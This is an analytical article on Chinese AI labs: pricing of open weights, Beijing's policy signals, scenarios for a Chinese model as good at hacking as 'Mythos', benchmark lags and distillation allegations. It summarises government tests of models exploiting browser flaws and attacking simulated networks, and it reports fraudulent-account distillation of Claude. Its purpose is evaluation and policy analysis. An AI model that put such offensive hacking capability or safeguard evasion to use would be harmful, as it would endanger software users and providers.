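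Zakaria, repeating Kevin Xu's argument, said that running a model like Kimi takes a dozen chips and a couple of million dollars. At Moonshot's price, $2 million would buy about 133 billion tokens of output, ignoring the charge for input. A government office that needs much less than that would save money by paying Moonshot.

Free weights could also lower the price indirectly, by letting other companies host the model and compete. On the day the K3 weights came out, seven companies were offering the model through the marketplace OpenRouter, but most charged the same as Moonshot. The license gives large hosts less room to undercut Moonshot. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot charged a third less for K3.1 Pro in October, but it set that price before it published the weights.

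Zhang was closer to the truth about K3, but poorer countries can choose cheaper open models. The July version of DeepSeek's V4 Flash takes up 167 gigabytes, which fits on two H200s. Its output costs 27 cents per million tokens, while K3's costs more than fifty times as much.

The need for a dozen chips also comes up in discussions of hackers. A senior Zhipu engineer told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little for China's security, because most people lack the computing power to run the largest models at a threatening scale. Zakaria was less reassured, since any organization or "evil rich guy" could afford a couple of million dollars. His argument is stronger, because a cost that a small country could manage will not stop a well-funded criminal group, and either could rent the chips.

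### What Xi endorsed

In July 2026, within days of K3's launch, Xi urged his audience at the World AI Conference in Shanghai to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing." Several commentators took this as a promise that Chinese companies would keep publishing their models.

The Strategist reads what Xi said more narrowly. He used a four-character slogan, "open source and openness" (开源开放), that first appeared in a 2017 policy document. State media have applied it to data sets, cloud computing and even chip designs. In a statement, the chair of a meeting at the same conference asked governments to respect companies' own choices about intellectual property. In 2025 Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, had written in *People's Daily* that the industry should treat open and closed source as "two legs." Judging by the wording, this narrower reading seems right, and it means Beijing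 could restrict the weights of a very powerful model without contradicting anything Xi said.

ChinaTalk's staff interpreted the speech differently. Zakaria thought Xi was telling companies that wanted to close their models not to. Zhang thought Xi was praising open source without criticizing closed models. Ottinger suggested that Xi was reassuring developers who feared a crackdown like the one that hit Jack Ma. Schneider recalled that Xi promised openness to the world at Davos in 2017, shortly before China began an economic pressure campaign against South Korea.

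Alibaba promised to open Qwen 3.8 only days after the speech, and both The Strategist and the technology analyst Ben Thompson, whom Willison cites, suspect a connection. But Moonshot had launched K3 that same week, so Alibaba may also have been responding to a competitor's success.

Beijing's interests may be a better guide to its future policy on open models than its slogans. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argues that open models bring the Communist Party too many political advantages for it to give them up. Cheung and Wang list several practical advantages. With a model's weights, ministries, banks and the army can run it offline on secret data, and no supplier can cut them off. Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to a published model. The United States has no legal tool to stop published weights from spreading.

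Only some of these benefits require companies to publish their models publicly. The government could ask a company for weights to use in its own offices, and a chipmaker could sign an agreement to get them. But Beijing would lose influence abroad if it kept the best models at home.

Some officials and scholars are considering controls on AI models. At a roundtable convened by China's Supreme People's Court in May, the legal scholar Chen Bing proposed three levels. Companies would only have to register basic models. Frontier models would need a security assessment and face export controls. Companies would in principle not publish technology central to national security. Reuters reported in July that the Commerce Ministry had met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on their most advanced models. Cheung and Wang wrote that none of this had reached legislation as of mid-August.

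### Three scenarios for a Chinese Mythos

ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, a July 2026 article, presents three scenarios for what Beijing would do when a Chinese company built a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos. All three use a fictional Zhipu model, GLM 6. Tang expected such a model by the end of the year, and an outside forecast cited in the notes to a ChinaTalk podcast gave February 2027.

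In Zakaria's "let it rip" scenario, Zhipu publishes GLM 6's weights within hours, as it would with any other model. Security experts then discover that the model can find unknown flaws in software, and companies around the world adopt it because it is excellent and cheap. Beijing can't recall the model, so it tightens the rules for the next one. Zakaria's main evidence was that GLM-5.2 and K3 had come out with no visible scrutiny, and he thought regulators check models for political content, not hacking skill.

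Zhang found this hard to reconcile with the government being very cautious. She suspected that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, knows more about unreleased models than its written rules suggest. Chinese state companies also have notoriously poor security, as Zakaria himself noted, so they could be among the first victims. But Ottinger said the Chinese government has long collected software flaws itself and does not seem to regard more of them as a domestic threat.

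Ottinger's scenario draws on Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for giving selected organizations early access to Mythos so they could repair their systems. In China, ministries and important state companies would get GLM 6 first, followed by trusted technology companies, and the public would eventually get a weakened version. Ottinger thought this likely because Anthropic had already shown how to do it and because Beijing wants its developers to have good tools.

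She also raised the best objections. Nearly every large Chinese technology company trains its own models, so Zhipu would be handing its technology to competitors. And no official would want to take responsibility for the eventual release, so a short evaluation could go on indefinitely. Zakaria added that a company short of cash loses money every week it waits.

In Zhang's scenario, the CAC summons Zhipu's leaders and arranges for government and military users to get the real GLM 6, while everyone else gets a weakened copy. The state partly absorbs the company and eventually uses the model to attack less-prepared countries. Zhang pointed to China's history of secret strategic projects, including its nuclear weapons program and industrial cities hidden in the interior, and a model would be easier to hide than a city. China also has enough AI companies that it would still have influence abroad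 if the state took one company's best model.

Zakaria objected that the state would have to know in advance that the model was exceptional, believe the company's claims about it, and then reverse its public position on openness. Schneider thought Xi had learned from his crackdown on technology companies that the state can't produce such breakthroughs itself. Zhang conceded that China has few star researchers and that many of them have lived abroad, which would make Beijing wary of giving them secret work.

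The four writers gave these odds:

| | Release as usual | Limited early access | State takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Zakaria | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Ottinger | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Zhang | 30% | 25% | 45% |

On the podcast, Schneider said that he, Zakaria and Ottinger had each given a takeover a 15% chance, but 15% is actually the average of their estimates. He had also put the scenarios to several AI models. DeepSeek's model gave a takeover a 30% chance and Kimi gave it 45%, the same as Zhang. Zhang joked that maybe the models knew something the staff didn't, but a Chinese company's model has no special access to the government's plans, and its answer may depend heavily on how the scenarios were worded.

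Sheehan's forecast combined the first two scenarios. On ChinaTalk's podcast *China's Mythos Moment*, he said that if Chinese models suddenly jumped to Mythos's level, the government would first secure its own systems and infrastructure. Companies would get access next, and eventually the weights would be published in full.

A partial test came within a month, when Zhipu announced on 14 August that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, an AI governance group, told Reuters he knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as its reason for such a delay. Zhipu spent the two weeks testing the model with vetted security partners and then published it under the MIT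 license, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

Anthropic later tested how often models could turn a software flaw into full control of a program. GLM-5.3 did so in 4% of trials, compared with 6% for an early version of Mythos, and GLM-5.2 never did. So a model close to Mythos had become free to download after a two-week delay. This is much nearer to Zakaria's scenario than to the others, although the security partners match a small part of Ottinger's. Zhipu presented the delay as its own decision.

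Moonshot took a different precaution with K3.1 Pro by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's results on its own test of exploiting real security flaws. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, the published version solved 81%, and the older K3 had solved 33.3%. The cuts reduced the model's hacking ability, but the published version is still far better at hacking than K3, which Moonshot released in July.

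These precautions are some evidence against Ottinger's impression that Chinese researchers would make their models exactly as safe as the law required, because no law is known to have required either step. Both companies also want foreign customers, and Moonshot was under pressure from Washington, where the White House had accused it in July of using banned Nvidia chips.

Zhipu has become more cautious with GLM-5.4. It opened the model to its coding subscribers on 23 November and said API access would come after a safety assessment. Moonshot had named a deadline for releasing the weights of both K3 and K3.1 Pro, but Zhipu said only that it would publish the GLM-5.4 weights "responsibly," after more work on safety. It also said its next model would be much larger and would arrive soon.

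## How far the companies are behind the American frontier

In July 2025 ChinaTalk quoted Nathan Lambert calling Kimi K2 the best open model available "by a clear margin." This put Moonshot's model ahead of DeepSeek's, but not level with the best closed American models. Lambert wrote that many people had compared K2 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet for its coding. Anthropic first released that model about a year earlier.

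Two months later, Jordan Schneider cited Lambert's tier list of Chinese labs in his introduction to Afra Wang's column on Alibaba. By Schneider's account, the list placed only Qwen and DeepSeek at the frontier, which excluded Moonshot even though it had recently released the best open model. Lambert may have been judging companies on their whole record. "Frontier" probably also meant the lead among Chinese labs, since Interconnects' *On China's open source AI trajectory*, from about the same time, refers to "our China open model rankings." The list soon went out of date. In November 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that Moonshot's K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release, though still behind the leading American models.

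By mid-2026 Aqib Zakaria believed that the United States was pulling away in both the quality and the size of its models. He said on ChinaTalk's July podcast that GLM-5.2 and then Kimi K3 had changed his mind. Schneider replied that K3 was "still pre-Mythos," meaning that it couldn't easily break into systems that nobody had yet secured against Mythos. They could both be right, since Zakaria was talking about how fast the Chinese companies were catching up and Schneider about whether they had reached a particular level.

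### The lag in months

The lag is usually measured by how long ago the best American models reached the level a Chinese model has now. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated its overall abilities as similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, so the lag was about six months. In April, CAISI (2026) had put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind.

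Others have made similar estimates. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of general capability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, covers only hacking. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated K3's lag on Epoch's index and on another from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

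| Source | Models | Ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | about 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall | about 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | about 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023 | Overall | 7 on average (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since January 2026 | Overall | 4 on average |
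| scaling01 | Kimi K3 | Overall, on Epoch's index | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 |

The two figures for K3 differ because the indexes measure different things. Agent tasks and short coding jobs, which K3 is good at, make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. Epoch's index accounts for how hard each test is. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which is seven months older.

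News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which makes it sound smaller. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives Bloomberg Intelligence's figure for June, down from 9% in May and a range of 10–15% over the previous year. Caixin Global (2026) cites 2.7% from Stanford's AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives about 3% for October.

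The percentage gap between two models' test scores depends heavily on how hard the tests are. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on a high-school mathematics competition and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 99.5%. On PortBench, which requires a model to rewrite a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview scored 80%.

A lag in months can also mislead, because it measures how long ago American models reached the level Chinese models have now. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, the Chinese models were no further behind the older models they had been matching, but they had much further to go to reach the top. The blogger scaling01 therefore also projected when they would reach Mythos Preview's level. The central estimate for both Moonshot and Zhipu was late December 2026, more than eight months after the announcement. Zakaria's earlier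 impression that America was pulling away may have been correct in this sense, even though UK AISI found that the lag in hacking had shrunk from the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025.

Government tests supported Schneider's view of K3. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) gave it 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web programs. K3 never managed to use one to take full control of that software, while the best American models did so with an average of 20. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, though nobody was defending the network.

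The gap in hacking soon narrowed. In August, four months after Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 came close to an early version of Mythos in Anthropic's test of exploiting software flaws.

### Makers' claims and outside tests

Zhipu said that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private so that companies can't train for it. CAISI's method was fair to Zhipu, even though CAISI is part of the US government, which wants America to win. It ran the published weights on its own servers and first reproduced two of Zhipu's reported scores to make sure its setup wasn't lowering the model's performance.

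Gordon (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* that Moonshot said K3 had "substantially outperformed" OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot's own results hardly justify that claim. By scaling01's count, K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 tests Moonshot published and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. In an outside test, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Fable 5 at 60, GPT-5.6 Sol at 59, K3 at 57 and GLM-5.2 at 51, which confirmed that K3 was close to the leaders on everyday work.

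The newest Chinese model with detailed outside results is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from October. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports scores from both Artificial Analysis and Moonshot. Here they are beside those of Claude Opus 5.5:

| Test | Scores from | K3.1 Pro | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business software tasks | Artificial Analysis | 73% | 70% |
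| Reasoning about documents | Artificial Analysis | 31% | 26% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | Artificial Analysis | 52% | 61% |
| CritPt (physics) | Artificial Analysis | 25% | 32% |
| Long coding jobs | Moonshot | 51.7 | 46.3 |
| Scientific computing | Moonshot | 38.1 | 63.3 |

Moonshot took some of its figures from other people's tests, which were run under different conditions. Still, both sets of results show K3.1 Pro ahead on some office work and coding and well behind on science. Artificial Analysis ranked it fourth overall with a score of 55, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The older K3 scored 44 on the same index, down from 57 in July, evidently because Artificial Analysis had made the index harder.

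That ranking is already out of date. Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and Zhipu launched GLM-5.4.

### How Moonshot built K2 with less computing power

Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said in early 2026 that the company could not simply use more computing power and so had to focus on research and efficiency. K2 is the best-documented example of this in ChinaTalk's coverage.

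K2 reuses the design of DeepSeek's V3 with more experts, so it uses 2.1% of them at a time, compared with V3's 3.1%. These figures exclude a shared expert that is always on in both models. The extra experts give K2 more room to store what it learns, while the calculation for each word depends mostly on the experts in use. Moonshot's tests had shown that models kept improving as the active share fell. To offset the resources the extra experts need, the company cut the number of attention heads, the parts of a model that relate the words in a text to one another.

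Copying V3 also reduced the risk of wasting a long training run, because DeepSeek's experiments had already shown that the design worked at large scale. K2 was much larger than Moonshot's earlier models and used a newer training method called Muon. The engineer Liu Shaowei explained that the team didn't want to add an unproven design to those two uncertainties.

Moonshot also needed examples of a model using software tools, such as apps for ordering food. Collecting them from real users would have been slow, so it simulated them. Flood Sung, another of its engineers, described the process:

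1. A model invents hundreds of settings, such as food delivery or a social network.
2. For these settings it invents thousands of tools, such as one that places an order or looks up a contact.
3. Different combinations of tools and instructions produce hundreds of thousands of agents.
4. Each agent gets tasks, from simple to complex, with a list of points for scoring the result.
5. A simulated user, with its own personality and way of writing, asks the agent to do a task.
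6. When the agent uses a tool, a simulator makes up a plausible response, and the agent continues from there.
7. The finished attempt is scored against the list, and Moonshot keeps the good ones for training.

The company never orders a real meal, so it can produce as many examples as its chips allow. But K2 learns from a model's predictions of how tools behave. If the simulator always accepts an order that a real restaurant would refuse, K2 won't learn to handle the refusal.

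### Distillation

A company can also get such examples from a competitor's model. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused Moonshot, MiniMax and DeepSeek of using fraudulent accounts to train their models on Claude's answers. It counted over 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, over 3.4 million by Moonshot and over 150,000 by DeepSeek.

Moonshot allegedly used hundreds of accounts to collect Claude's work on tool use, coding, data analysis and images, and later tried to reconstruct the reasoning behind Claude's answers. Anthropic said it identified Moonshot because data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of the company's senior staff.

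Anthropic describes this evidence but hasn't published it. The company has an interest in the conclusion because it competes with Moonshot and supports limits on chip exports to China. It also argued that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on American models. The number of exchanges doesn't show how much they improved Kimi, and Anthropic gave no dates for Moonshot's activity, so its statement doesn't show that K2 benefited.

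The dispute grew after K3 came out. On 22 July three senior American officials said that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5 to make K3. Colville's *Moonshot, Revisited* collects several outsiders' responses. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tested K3 and concluded that its training had included data from an older Claude model but not from Fable 5. Kevin Xu pointed out that distillation is not legally theft of intellectual property in the United States. Lambert argued that Moonshot would still have had to do much of the work itself.

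Greenblatt's finding is consistent with the release dates, since Anthropic had launched Fable 5 only 37 days before K3. But the short gap doesn't rule out some late copying. Anthropic said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Moonshot also relies on Claude to write code. One of its engineers told Colville's group in April that the team had switched to Claude Code after K2's launch, and that he no longer reads the code his agent writes. Claude Code and distillation would both help Moonshot follow the American companies more closely, but neither is an obvious way to overtake them.

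### Whether compute matters

On the July podcast, Zakaria asked why the gap wasn't growing much if computing power is so important, and wondered whether Chinese companies were renting chips in Malaysia. The case for American export controls depends on Chinese models falling further behind as chips run short.

The companies probably get some of their computing power by renting chips. Schneider wrote in September 2025 that ByteDance and Alibaba were mostly trying to use Nvidia chips outside China. Lambert expected China's leading models to depend on Nvidia and other Western chips for the foreseeable future, so export controls still affect what these companies can do.

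Schneider answered that training is only one use for chips. A company also needs them to run its model for customers, which earns the money for the next one. He said there was ten times as much computing power outside China as inside it. Even if Chinese models were equally good and free, the rest of the world could have ten times as many AI agents inventing things and raising productivity.

He gave no source for the ratio, which compares China with the rest of the world, not just the United States. Counting chips by location also leaves out those that Chinese companies rent abroad. But his argument would still hold if the ratio were smaller. Chinese companies could halve their disadvantage by building models that need half as much computing power for the same work, but only if they kept those models to themselves. Once they publish the weights, anyone with more chips can run the same efficient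 model.

K3's launch supports Schneider's point about serving customers. Moonshot restricted access on 19 July, three days after the release, because it could not meet demand.

Zakaria's best objection was that customers will choose a cheaper open model if it is nearly as good as the leading one, and then OpenAI and Anthropic won't be able to pay for new models either. Schneider thought they would "figure it out." K3 is less of a threat to them than its price suggests. It costs $15 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Fable 5, but Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it cost an average of $0.94 per task, only about a tenth less than GPT-5.6 Sol at $1.04, though Opus 4.8 cost $1.80.

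People at the Chinese companies have been less optimistic than Zakaria. In the January 2026 discussion that ChinaTalk published as *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, Lin Junyang, who then led Qwen, said a Chinese company had at most a 20% chance of taking the lead within three to five years. Moonshot's engineers told Colville's group that they were "unlikely" to catch up with the American frontier because they lacked computing power. They were trying to impress their visitors, so the admission is probably sincere, although a company that fears tighter export controls also has a reason to sound harmless.
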